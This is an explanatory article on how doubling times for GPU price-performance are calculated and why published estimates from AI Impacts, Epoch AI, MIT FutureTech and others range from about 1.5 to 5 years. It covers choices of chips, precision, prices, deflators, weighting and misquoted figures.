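# Why published doubling times for GPU price-performance disagree

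## How a price-performance doubling time is calculated

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many calculations in parallel. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but the same parallelism suits the matrix arithmetic of machine learning, and GPUs have become the standard hardware for training and running AI models. "AI accelerator" is a broader term for any chip built or bought mainly for AI work, including data-center GPUs and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

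A price-performance doubling time is the number of years it takes for the amount of computing a dollar buys to double. Published doubling times for GPUs and other AI chips range from about one and a half years to about five. After ten years, a fixed budget would buy about a hundred times as much computing at the fastest rate, but only four times as much at the slowest. Despite this range, nearly all the published figures come from the same short calculation.

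### The quantities that go in

Chip makers state speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, and an operation is one addition or multiplication. Most studies use the theoretical peak from the maker's data sheet, which is calculated from the chip's specifications rather than measured. A footnote in AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) shows the calculation for Nvidia's Tesla K40, which has 960 arithmetic units for 64-bit numbers. Each unit does two operations per clock cycle, and the chip runs at 745 million cycles a second, so its peak for these numbers is 1.43 trillion FLOP/s. Real programs run below the peak. Training a machine-learning model might reach 20 to 70 percent of it, according to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) by Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles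 data on AI models and hardware.

A chip has several peak speeds, one for each kind of arithmetic. Precision is the number of bits the chip uses for each number: 32 (FP32) for most graphics work, 16 (FP16) for much of AI, and 8 or 4 on recent chips. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* A tensor core is a unit on the chip that does only the multiply-and-add steps of matrix arithmetic. Nvidia's first version, from 2017, did 64 of these steps in a single clock cycle. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have also offered sparsity, a feature that doubles the quoted peak when at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero. Dense figures leave out that doubling. On Nvidia's H100, the dense 16-bit tensor-core peak is about 15 times the ordinary 32-bit peak.

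Price-performance is a GPU's peak FLOP/s divided by its purchase price in dollars. The ratio excludes electricity, cooling and repairs. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) price Nvidia's B200 at 40,000 dollars for 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP/s. That is about 56 billion FLOP/s per dollar, or about 18 dollars per trillion FLOP/s.

### From a list of chips to a doubling time

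The calculation starts from a list of chips, each with a date, a peak performance and a price. The four chips below are invented. TFLOP/s means a trillion FLOP/s, and GFLOP/s means a billion FLOP/s.

| Chip | Launch year | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Price (dollars) | GFLOP/s per dollar | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2016 | 10 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.693 |
| B | 2018 | 30 | 10,000 | 3 | 1.099 |
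| C | 2021 | 120 | 12,000 | 10 | 2.303 |
| D | 2024 | 600 | 30,000 | 20 | 2.996 |

The fifth column is peak performance divided by price. If price-performance y grows by a constant percentage each year, it follows the curve y = A × e^(bt), where t is the time in years and A is the starting level. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln y = ln A + bt, whose slope b determines the growth rate. Fitting this line to the data is called a log-linear fit. Del Sozzo and colleagues state this model, and AI Impacts describes its exponential trendline as "the linear fit through the log of the data".

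Ordinary least squares finds the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. Its slope is

b = Σ (t − mean t)(ln y − mean ln y) / Σ (t − mean t)²

The four chips are at t = 0, 2, 5 and 8 years after 2016, with a mean of 3.75. The numerator of the fraction is 11.09 and the denominator is 36.75, so b = 0.302. The doubling time is ln 2 / b = 0.693 / 0.302 = 2.3 years. Yearly growth is e^b − 1, or 35 percent.

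A shortcut is to compare only chips A and D. Price-performance rises tenfold in the eight years between them, which gives a doubling time of 2.4 years. The fit gives a slightly faster rate because chip B lies below the line from A to D and chip C lies above it, which makes the fitted line steeper. In real data the two methods can differ by more. Zheng and colleagues fit a line through data-center GPUs and find that the price of a trillion FLOP/s falls by about 30 percent a year. They illustrate the fall with the V100, released in 2017, at 92 dollars and the B200, released in 2024, at 16 dollars. Those two chips alone imply a fall of only 22 percent a year.

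Fitting logarithms also changes how errors are weighted. On the logarithmic scale, a chip 20 percent above the line counts as the same size of error whether it dates from 2016 or 2024. On the original scale, a 20 percent error at chip D would be ten times as large as one at chip A, and a hundred times as large after squaring, so the newest chips would almost entirely determine the result. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms still assumes a constant growth rate. AI Impacts found that linear and exponential curves both fitted its 32-bit data on later selling prices relatively well, and chose the exponential because earlier progress had followed one.

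Multiplying every chip's figure by the same constant moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. For example, Epoch AI's 2023 report spreads a chip's price over two years of use and counts total operations per dollar, which for purchased chips multiplies every figure by the number of seconds in two years. Using peak rather than real performance doesn't affect the doubling time either, provided that the ratio between them stays constant. An earlier page by AI Impacts reports a constant ratio only as an impression, without a measurement. If the share of peak performance that programs achieve fell from 50 to 30 percent over ten years, a doubling time of 2.3 years at the peak would be 2.8 years in practice.

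### Converting between rates

Authors state the slope in several ways. Some give yearly growth g (0.30 for 30 percent), some a doubling time, and some a tenfold time, the years it takes price-performance to grow by a factor of ten. Others count orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The conversions are:

- b = ln(1 + g), and g = e^b − 1
- doubling time = ln 2 / b
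- tenfold time = ln 10 / b = 3.32 × doubling time
- orders of magnitude per year = b / 2.303 = 1 / tenfold time
- yearly fall in price per FLOP/s = 1 − e^(−b) = g / (1 + g)

In its study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI reports the same growth rate in three ways: doubling every 2.46 years, growing tenfold every 8.17 years, and growing by 0.122 orders of magnitude a year. A common mistake when calculating doubling time from an annual growth rate g is to divide 0.693 (ln 2) by g instead of by ln(1 + g). At 50 percent annual growth, this gives 1.4 years instead of the correct 1.7.

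| Yearly rise in FLOP/s per dollar | Yearly fall in price per FLOP/s | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.0% | 4.96 | 16.5 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 3.80 | 12.6 | 0.079 |
| 30% | 23.1% | 2.64 | 8.8 | 0.114 |
| 31.6% | 24.0% | 2.53 | 8.4 | 0.119 |
| 42.9% | 30.0% | 1.94 | 6.5 | 0.155 |
| 45% | 31.0% | 1.87 | 6.2 | 0.161 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 1.71 | 5.7 | 0.176 |
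| 100% | 50.0% | 1.00 | 3.3 | 0.301 |

The first two columns cause the most confusion. Suppose the price per FLOP/s falls by 24 percent a year. Computing that cost a dollar last year costs 76 cents now, so a dollar buys 1 / 0.76 = 1.316 times as much, a rise of 31.6 percent. Both percentages describe the same progress, so it would be a mistake to treat a 24 percent fall in one source and a 31.6 percent rise in another as a disagreement. Equal percentages can also describe different rates of progress. Zheng and colleagues' 30 percent is a fall in price, with a halving time of just under two years, while the 30 percent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues list for Epoch AI is a rise in performance per dollar, which takes 2.6 years to double.

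Authors do not always make clear whether a percentage is the yearly rise in performance per dollar or the yearly fall in the price of performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Baily and co-authors, who studied the effect of generative AI on productivity, found that the price per trillion FLOP/s fell about 24 percent a year, with performance rising 23 percent and prices falling 1 percent. But 1.23 / 0.99 is 1.24, which is a rise of 24 percent in performance per dollar and a fall of under 20 percent in the price of performance. This does not prove that the figure is mislabeled, because averages of yearly rates need not combine exactly, but it is a reason to check which percentage is meant before converting it to a doubling time.

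The same change in growth rate changes the doubling time more when growth is slow. Going from 15 to 20 percent growth a year cuts the doubling time from 4.96 to 3.80 years, a difference of 14 months. Going from 45 to 50 percent cuts it from 1.87 to 1.71 years, a difference of less than two months. This happens because the doubling time has b in its denominator, so a small increase in b shortens it by about (ln 2 / b²) times that increase, and this factor is much larger when b is small.

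The difference between two doubling times can be a misleading measure of how far two studies disagree. After ten years, 20 percent annual growth gives a buyer 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as 15 percent growth, and 50 percent growth gives 1.4 times as much as 45 percent. These practical differences are nearly equal, but the gap in doubling times is about seven times larger for the first pair. Slopes, measured in orders of magnitude per year, are the safer scale for comparing studies.

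### Raw performance and Moore's law

Raw performance is measured in FLOP/s per chip and doesn't account for price. Price-performance is performance divided by price, so on a logarithmic scale its slope equals the performance slope minus the price slope. The four invented chips have a performance slope of 0.506 (doubling every 1.4 years) and a price slope of 0.204 (doubling every 3.4 years), which leaves the 0.302 found above. Using 1.4 years as the doubling time for computing per dollar would greatly overstate its rate of improvement.

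The gap between the doubling times for performance and price-performance depends on how prices changed. Across Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, the two are close, at 2.31 years for FLOP/s and 2.46 years for FLOP/s per dollar, which may be why people confuse them. They differ much more for Nvidia's data-center GPUs because launch prices rose by about 15 percent a year while performance grew.

Moore's law is even further removed from price-performance. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it doesn't cover arithmetic speed or price. More transistors can mean more FLOP/s, but designers can also get more FLOP/s from the same number of transistors by using them for tensor cores, and makers can charge more for the resulting chip. To draw Moore's law on its price-performance charts, Epoch AI had to assume that FLOP/s also double every two years, and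 it called the comparison rough.

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also describes raw performance. In its original form, GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, a doubling time of 1.1 years. A 2024 version puts the gain at a thousandfold in eight years, but it compares a 16-bit peak at the start with a 4-bit peak at the end that includes sparsity, so part of the gain comes from a change in what counts as an operation.

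### Seven choices

The formula leaves little room for dispute. The inputs leave a lot, and anyone who produces a doubling time has to settle seven things:

1. Chips: all GPUs, only data-center models or all AI accelerators, each counted once or weighted by sales.
2. Arithmetic: which precision, with or without tensor cores and sparsity, or a blend such as Total Processing Performance (TPP), peak operations per second multiplied by bit width.
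3. Price: the release price at launch, the street price at which the chip sells later, or a share of the cost of a whole server.
4. Deflator: the price index that turns dollars of different years into dollars of constant purchasing power, or none.
5. Average or frontier: a line through all the chips, or only through the best at each date, by some rule for "best".
6. Years: where the series starts and ends, and whether it allows for a structural break, a date at which its level or growth rate changes lastingly.
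7. Error method: how to work out the margin of error around the slope.

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance for chips sold since 2023 has grown 49 percent a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 accelerators, weighted by spending. It measures performance in TPP and uses one typical purchase price for most of the chips, adjusted for inflation with the consumer price index. Epoch AI fitted a line to the average for all purchases in each of twelve quarters, then calculated the margin of error by refitting the line to random resamples of the data. Leaving out the inflation adjustment alone lowers the growth rate to 45 percent.

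## What the main studies report

Epoch AI reports one of the shortest published doubling times, 1.7 years for chips sold since 2023. AI Impacts reports one of the longest, 5.1 years for GPUs on sale between 2011 and 2020. The two groups had different aims, which explain many of their choices.

### What each group wanted to know

AI Impacts collected GPU prices to help predict progress in AI. It needed the price at which someone could actually buy computing at each date, so it relied mainly on street prices and used launch prices as supporting evidence. It tracked only the cheapest computing available after discarding the lowest 5 percent of prices per FLOP/s in each period, because a brief discount on a few chips presumably doesn't affect AI progress. By launch price, the cheapest GPU it knew of dated from 2017 and cost three cents per GFLOP/s of 32-bit arithmetic. It offered $20 to anyone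 in a Facebook group of about 750 people who could find a cheaper one, and nobody had claimed the money after two months. Its 38,138 street prices for 352 GPUs appear to come from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. This is a weakness in a forecast about AI companies, and AI Impacts concedes that the prices companies pay in bulk may matter more for its purposes.

Epoch AI studies the inputs to AI training, including hardware. In 2022, it was mainly interested in how much computing developers might use for large AI experiments. It described the past trend and made no projection. It found a doubling time of 2.46 years and compared this with a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who had assumed a close figure of 2.5 years. In 2023, Epoch AI surveyed everything on the data sheet that affects training, including memory, energy use and the links between chips. Price-performance was one of several measures, and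 the estimate covers only 33 of the 47 chips in the survey.

Two later estimates from Epoch AI are narrower in scope. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) covers leading data-center hardware. To make prices comparable, Epoch AI included the cost of the server by dividing the price of a DGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU server, by eight. The 2026 estimate is for the average dollar spent on AI chips, so Epoch AI weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it.

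Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT FutureTech measured the technical progress of Nvidia's data-center GPUs to study future limits on scientific research and the effects of US export controls on advanced chips. They excluded desktop and workstation GPUs because their graphics features would make the comparison less clear. They did not adjust prices for inflation, so that readers could compare the results with price studies by statistical agencies. Price was the hardest of their measures to collect because Nvidia typically announces no retail price for its top chips, and they had release prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs. The doubling times in their abstract, 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.67 years for 32-bit, describe speed alone. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8 percent a year for 16-bit and 31.3 percent for 32-bit, which imply doubling times of 2.0 and 2.5 years.

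Baily and co-authors considered the cost of computing as part of a study of productivity, *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025). Del Sozzo and colleagues took their figures from TechPowerUp, an online database that covers mobile, desktop, workstation and data-center GPUs. They used ordinary 32-bit speed and left out tensor cores.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) is a chart for general readers with a downloadable dataset, adapted from Epoch AI's hardware data. It doesn't include a doubling time, so anyone who wants one has to choose a range of years and fit a line. Our World in Data updated the series in July 2024 and October 2025, and scheduled the next update for October 2026.

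The oldest of these GPU estimates, published by the Median Group in 2018, is a doubling time of 1.5 years. Epoch AI lists it among earlier work, along with long-run series for other kinds of computers, such as the economist William Nordhaus's.

### The results side by side

The table gives every result as a doubling time. "Current" marks work published since the start of 2025, and "history" marks older work, which may still be accurate for the period it covers. A dash means that the row's source does not give that information.

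| Study | Status | Chips | Years | Arithmetic | Price | Deflator | Fit | Doubling time (years) | Interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group 2018, as listed by Epoch AI | History | 223 GPUs | – | 32-bit | – | – | – | 1.5 | – |
| AI Impacts 2020 | History | 352 GPUs | 2011–2020 | 32-bit | Street | Consumer prices | Cheapest in each 10 days | 5.1 | 4.9–5.4 (95%) |
| AI Impacts 2020 | History | GPUs with a 16-bit peak | 2015–2020 | 16-bit | Street | Consumer prices | Cheapest in each 30 days | 3.0 | 2.6–3.3 (95%) |
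| AI Impacts 2020 | History | GPUs with a 16-bit peak | 2015–2020 | 16-bit multiply-add | Street | Consumer prices | Cheapest in each 30 days | 1.4 | 1.2–1.6 (95%) |
| AI Impacts 2020 | History | GPUs from public lists | 2007–2020 | 32-bit | Release | Consumer prices | Cheapest so far | 3.8 | – |
| Epoch AI 2022 | History | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | – | – | All chips | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 (95%) |
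| Epoch AI 2022 | History | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | – | – | All chips | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 (95%) |
| Epoch AI 2022 | History | 57 top GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | – | – | Best of each month | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 (95%) |
| Epoch AI 2023 | History | 33 machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit | Release, or cloud rent | Adjusted, index not named | All chips | 2.1 | 1.6–2.9 (90%) |
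| Rahman 2024, for Epoch AI | History | Leading data-center GPUs | – | – | Eighth of a server | Producer prices, data industry | – | 2.6 | – |
| Baily and co-authors 2025, as reported by Del Sozzo and colleagues | Current | Nvidia and AMD GPUs of all classes | – | 32-bit, no tensor cores | – | – | Average yearly rates | 2.5 or 3.2 | – |
| Our World in Data 2025 | Current | GPUs for machine learning | – | 32-bit | Release | Consumer prices | None | None stated | – |
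| Del Sozzo and colleagues 2026 | Current | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit, dense | Release | None | All chips | 2.0 | 90%, in a chart only |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues 2026 | Current | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit, dense | Release | None | All chips | 2.5 | 90%, in a chart only |
| Epoch AI 2026 | Current | 24 accelerators, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | TPP | One typical price for most chips | Consumer prices | Quarterly averages | 1.7 | 1.4–2.3 (90%) |

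For 32-bit arithmetic, published doubling times range from 1.5 to 5.1 years, and both extremes are old results. The current results are closer together, from 1.7 to 2.5 years, or up to 3.2 on the slower reading of Baily and co-authors. Zheng and colleagues' 30 percent yearly fall in price implies a doubling time of 1.9 years, which is also in this range. The current figures cover different chips and arithmetic, so part of the agreement may be coincidence.

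In 2022, Epoch AI judged doubling times below two years or above three implausible for GPUs over the previous 15 years. AI Impacts' estimate of 5.1 years is far outside that range, although most of the period it covers falls within those 15 years. AI Impacts tracked the cheapest chips at street prices, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 1.7 years is also outside the range, but it covers later years and counts performance in bits.

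Citing a result only as "Epoch AI found" is incomplete, because the institute's main results are 2.46, 2.1, 2.6 and 1.7 years, for four different definitions. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their growth per dollar with a single Epoch AI figure of 30 percent a year at both 16 and 32 bits, which matches Rahman's estimate. The 2.1 years that Epoch AI reported in 2023 for 32-bit arithmetic is equivalent to 39 percent a year. The 31 percent for Nvidia's data-center GPUs is close to the 30 percent figure but noticeably below 39 percent, although still within Epoch AI's interval.

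The studies also share data, so matching results aren't always independent. Epoch AI built its 2022 dataset by merging the Median Group's 223 GPUs with 413 from a 2019 study by Sun and colleagues. A year later, Epoch AI used data from Sun and colleagues again and reported a doubling time of 2.5 years for general GPUs, close to the earlier 2.46. AI Impacts, Baily and co-authors, and Del Sozzo and colleagues all drew on TechPowerUp. Del Sozzo and colleagues also used Epoch AI's dataset as a source of release prices.

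### Faulty data and misquoted figures

Some of the spread comes from mistakes. While preparing its 2022 study, Epoch AI found and reported problems in the Median Group's estimates, which the Median Group then corrected. Epoch AI mentions this in a footnote without naming the problems. It lists 1.5 years for the Median Group in its tables without indicating there whether that figure predates the correction. Without this figure, the shortest 32-bit doubling time listed would be about 2.1 years.

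Epoch AI looked up 15 GPUs from before 2006 in the merged data and found a published FLOP/s figure for only one, the graphics chip in Microsoft's Xbox 360. The Median Group had somehow obtained estimates for the others. Epoch AI thought these points looked "fishy" on the chart and dropped everything before 2006. It does not say whether these problems were the faults the Median Group corrected.

AI Impacts measured how much unreliable data can change a result. Only as a check, it analysed a second collection of street prices, from the data-sharing site Kaggle, which contained clear errors. For example, one GPU, the FirePro S7150, was listed at a low price in 2014, two years before its release. The Kaggle data alone gave a doubling time of 3.6 years for 32-bit arithmetic, compared with 5.1 years in the main data (tenfold times of about 12 and 17 years). Some of that gap may come from the shorter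 period and different shops that the Kaggle prices cover, rather than from errors.

Mistakes also enter when one group quotes another. In its list of earlier work, Epoch AI gives AI Impacts' 32-bit result as a doubling time of 4.4 years and a tenfold time of 14.7 years. AI Impacts' own conclusion is 17 years per tenfold, or 5.1 years per doubling. The number 14.7 doesn't appear among AI Impacts' results, but there is a likely explanation. AI Impacts reports that, at release prices, the cost of a 32-bit FLOP/s fell by about 17 percent a year. Someone who takes this for a 17 percent yearly rise in performance per dollar gets a tenfold time of ln 10 / ln 1.17 = 14.7 years. The same slip reproduces Epoch AI's other two figures for AI Impacts:

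| Arithmetic | Yearly fall in price per FLOP/s, release prices | Tenfold time if misread as a rise (years) | Tenfold time listed by Epoch AI (years) | Correct tenfold time for the fall (years) | AI Impacts' conclusion, street prices (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 17% | 14.7 | 14.7 | 12.4 | 17 |
| 16-bit | 26% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 16-bit multiply-add | 46% | 6.1 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 5 |

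Three matches to the first decimal are unlikely to be chance. If this is what happened, Epoch AI made two changes at once. It used the launch-price series instead of the street prices that AI Impacts preferred, and it treated a fall in price as an equal rise in performance per dollar. The two changes partly cancel at 32 bits and almost completely cancel at 16 bits, so the listed 10.0 years agrees with AI Impacts' conclusion by accident. The misquotation makes AI Impacts' results look closer together than they are. Epoch AI says tenfold times in earlier work range from about 6 to 15 years depending on precision, while AI Impacts' conclusions range from 5 to 17. Epoch AI's claim that its own 32-bit trend is faster than AI Impacts' holds with any of these numbers.

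AI Impacts gives two inconsistent figures for 16-bit arithmetic in 2015 and 2016, before demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed up GPU prices. It reports that the price of a given level of performance fell by 14 percent a year, and that a tenfold fall would take about 8 years. At 14 percent a year, a tenfold fall would take 15 years, with a doubling time of 4.6 years. A tenfold fall in 8 years requires a fall of 25 percent a year, with a doubling time of 2.4 years. AI Impacts' other pairs of figures are consistent, and its summary table repeats the 8 years, which suggests that the 14 percent is wrong. The discrepancy matters because AI Impacts uses the early figures to argue that the mining boom did not distort its trends. Over the whole period, a tenfold fall took 10 years, so progress before the boom was a little faster than that if the 8 years is right, but much slower if the 14 percent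 is right.

Rounding adds slightly to the disagreement. AI Impacts estimated that price-performance for 16-bit multiply-add arithmetic, measured at street prices, grew tenfold every 4.5 years, but rounded this to 5 years in its conclusion. These figures correspond to doubling times of 1.4 and 1.5 years.

In a copy of its page archived on October 22, 2025, Our World in Data described the performance in its series as measured by "AI-specific benchmark tests", but in the copy from the next day it described it as theoretical peak performance at 32-bit precision. The second description matches the source, because Epoch AI takes its computing performance figures from hardware data sheets. Anyone who relied on the first description would have thought the series measured what chips achieve in practice.

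The figures for Baily and co-authors are second-hand, and it is unclear what their 24 percent a year measures. If it is a fall in the price per TFLOP/s, as Del Sozzo and colleagues report, the doubling time is 2.5 years. If it is a rise in performance per dollar, as the separate rates for performance (up 23 percent) and prices (down 1 percent) suggest, the doubling time is 3.2 years. Determining which reading is right would require checking the original paper.

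How Baily and co-authors' result compares with the one for Nvidia's data-center GPUs depends on how their 24 percent figure is read. Del Sozzo and colleagues write that their own results for the Nvidia GPUs differ widely from Baily and co-authors', partly because they measure TFLOP/s per dollar while Baily and co-authors measure dollars per TFLOP/s. But inverting the ratio only changes the sign of the slope and leaves the doubling time the same. The results do differ widely for performance and price taken separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 32-bit performance rose by 51 percent a year and release prices by 15 percent, while Baily and co-authors found slower performance growth at nearly constant prices. If the 24 percent is a yearly fall in price per TFLOP/s, however, performance per dollar rose by 31.6 percent a year in Baily and co-authors' data, almost the same as the 31.3 percent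 that Del Sozzo and colleagues found at the same precision.

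## Which chips are counted and how they are weighted

Gaming cards, data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs may improve at different rates, so a doubling time depends on which of them a study includes and how it weights them. Nearly all published studies count every model once, whether its maker sold a few thousand units or several million.

### The lists

Epoch AI's 2022 study uses a broad list of 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, including gaming cards. Each GPU needed a known peak 32-bit performance and a price. Epoch AI counted near-identical versions, such as Nvidia's K40c and K40d, as one model. The price requirement excluded the most GPUs, since Epoch AI knew the peak performance of 1,848 but had prices for only about a quarter as many. The GPUs with prices tended to be the faster ones, but performance grew at almost the same rate in both groups. The missing GPUs don't seem to distort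 the performance trend, but the same check can't be done for price trends because those GPUs have no recorded prices.

To find the GPUs that matter for AI, Epoch AI listed the hardware used in 75 papers that introduced milestone machine-learning models. The list had 42 GPU models, 26 of which were among the 470. In 2023, Epoch AI used a similar rule for a separate list of 47 chips common in notable machine-learning experiments, this time including TPUs. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for these chips, compared with 2.5 years for GPUs in general. Performance alone doubled every 2.3 years in both groups, so the gap must come from prices or from which chips had a recorded price.

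Epoch AI's list has since grown to over 180 chips. It now includes a chip if someone used it to train a notable model or if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning. It also includes chips clearly built for machine learning, judging by their description, number formats or product family, even if there is no record of their use in a notable model.

Del Sozzo and colleagues list Nvidia data-center GPUs from the C870 (2007) to the B300 (2025). They leave out "superchips", which combine GPUs with a general-purpose processor. Epoch AI's 2026 series covers 24 accelerators from six designers and includes superchips. It uses the GB200 and GB300, the superchip versions of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300, because buyers get most Blackwell GPUs in that form.

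| Study | Rule for entry | Weight of each chip | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | Any GPU with a 32-bit peak and a price | Equal | 2.46 |
| Epoch AI 2022, AI GPUs | Same, and used in a milestone AI paper | Equal | 2.07 |
| Epoch AI 2023 | Common in notable AI experiments | Equal | 2.1 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues 2026 | Nvidia data-center GPUs | Equal | 2.5 at 32 bits, 2.0 at 16 bits |
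| Epoch AI 2026 | Accelerators with sales and price data | Share of spending | 1.7 |

### The composition effect

Performance per dollar improved faster for GPUs used in AI papers than for GPUs in general. Makers may have improved those GPUs faster, but researchers may also have changed which GPUs they bought. Statisticians call the effect of such a change in purchases a composition effect, meaning that a group's average moves because its membership changes.

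Measured doubling times come out too short if researchers use middling GPUs for early years and the best ones for later years. Suppose performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years for all GPUs, and the best GPUs always give twice as much per dollar as middling ones. From 2010 to 2020, both kinds double four times, a 16-fold improvement. Switching from middling GPUs in 2010 to the best ones in 2020 adds a fifth doubling, so the researchers would measure a 32-fold improvement and a doubling time of 2.0 years instead of 2.5.

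On a logarithmic scale, the effect is a simple sum:

slope for the GPUs in use = slope for all GPUs + yearly growth of the lead that the GPUs in use have over the rest

In Epoch AI's 2022 data, performance per dollar grew by 0.146 orders of magnitude a year for GPUs used in AI papers and 0.122 for all GPUs. The difference of 0.024 means that performance per dollar grew about 6 percent a year faster for the AI GPUs, which compounds to a factor of 2.3 over 15 years. A shift toward better-value GPUs in AI papers would explain the whole gap if those GPUs offered typical performance per dollar in 2006 and 2.3 times the typical level by 2021.

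Epoch AI found that older AI GPUs had middling performance per dollar, while the latest were among the best. It suggested that laboratories had spent more to get top GPUs, in which case the faster trend among AI GPUs would reflect investment decisions rather than faster hardware progress. It also noted that the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant. For these reasons, it called a doubling time of 2 years too aggressive and preferred about 2.5 years as the estimate of hardware progress.

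Epoch AI inferred the change in buying habits from the chips in the papers and didn't measure what laboratories spent. Buying faster GPUs produces the effect only if they also give more performance for the money, and the fastest ones usually cost more. In the 2023 study's data, Epoch AI also found that AI chips had historically given less 32-bit performance per dollar than other GPUs, which complicates the explanation. The best value was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX.

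AI chips could have been catching up despite a low average over the whole period, and 32-bit figures understate the performance of chips with tensor cores. Epoch AI also suspected that buyers of AI chips were paying for features the ratio leaves out, such as fast connections between chips. A gaming card can be a poor choice for a cluster of thousands of chips even if its price per FLOP/s is low.

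Whether to remove the composition effect depends on the question. A laboratory that switches to better-value GPUs gets more computing for its money, so 2.07 years is a fair account of what AI researchers gained. But once everyone uses the best-value GPUs, switching brings no further gain and price-performance improves only as fast as the hardware does, so 2.5 years is the safer figure to extrapolate.

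### The case against broad lists

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that broad lists give "a great deal of weight to seldom-used systems". In a regression that counts every model once, a little-known card affects the slope as much as a chip that fills whole data centers. Nvidia makes over 90 percent of data-center GPU sales, so Del Sozzo and colleagues believe its data-center GPUs show the rate of progress most firms using AI face. They add that expensive chips are more likely to use new designs, which makes them a better indicator of innovation.

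They are right about the weights, but a narrower list only partly solves the problem. Their full list of 102 GPUs includes six versions of the K40, from the Kepler generation that began in 2012, but only one chip from the Blackwell Ultra generation, the B300. Each GPU in their price analysis still counts once, so an obscure variant with a known price has the same weight as the B200.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with Epoch AI's to show how the choice of chips affects estimates of growth. They find that speed grows 62 percent a year at 16 bits and 51 percent at 32 bits, compared with Epoch AI's 36 and 28 percent. For performance per dollar, the gap shrinks to 11 percentage points at 16 bits and almost disappears at 32 bits. They attribute the differences to the 170 varied devices in Epoch AI's data and to Epoch AI's separate treatment of tensor cores.

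The explanation about varied devices doesn't fit the per-dollar figures very well. Epoch AI's 30 percent per-dollar figure matches Rahman's estimate for Epoch AI. If they are the same estimate, both sides of the comparison use narrow lists of chips, so the comparison can't show the effect of using a broad list.

The all-GPU estimate from 2022 makes a better comparison. Its 32-bit doubling time, which includes gaming cards, is almost the same as the one Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data-center GPUs alone. But Del Sozzo and colleagues also switched to tensor-core figures once 32-bit versions became available, covered four more years and did not adjust for inflation, so the close match may come from differences that cancel out.

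The cleanest evidence comes from Epoch AI, which changed the list of chips and kept the rest of the method the same in 2022. It did so again in 2023, except that it used cloud rents for some AI chips. Both times, using the list of AI chips shortened the doubling time by about 0.4 years. In the 2022 data, this raised estimated growth from 33 to 40 percent a year. The effect is modest compared with the range of published doubling times, and the samples are too small to rule out an effect of zero.

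### Weighting by spending

The spending weights in Epoch AI's 2026 series deal with seldom-used chips directly. For each quarter Q, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

where i runs over the chips sold in that quarter. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply each chip's TPP by the number sold and add up the results. This is the total performance that buyers got.
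2. Multiply each chip's price by the number sold and add up the results. This is the total they paid, which Epoch AI converts to dollars of late 2025.
3. Divide the total performance by the total paid.

The same average equals Σ sᵢ × (TPPᵢ / priceᵢ), where sᵢ is chip i's share of the quarter's spending, so a chip with half of the spending gets half of the weight. The table shows the calculation for the last quarter of 2024 on Epoch AI's scale, where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. The H20 is a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China, and Trainium2 is an Amazon chip.

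| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending (billion dollars) | Share of spending | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.32 | 4.02 | 10% | 0.03 |
| H100 and H200 | 0.90 | 19.62 | 51% | 0.46 |
| GB200 | 1.72 | 7.70 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Trainium2 | 4.26 | 0.78 | 2% | 0.09 |
| TPU v6e | 5.72 | 0.73 | 2% | 0.11 |
| Other | 1.75 | 5.68 | 15% | 0.26 |
| Total | | 38.53 | 100% | 1.29 |

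If each row counted once, the average would be 2.4, nearly twice as high, because Trainium2 and the TPU v6e would count as much as the H100. Repeating the calculation for all twelve quarters and fitting a line to the logarithms gives growth of 49 percent a year, the same as Epoch AI's own result.

The weights apply only within each quarter. Every quarter counts equally in the final fit, even though spending rose from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025.

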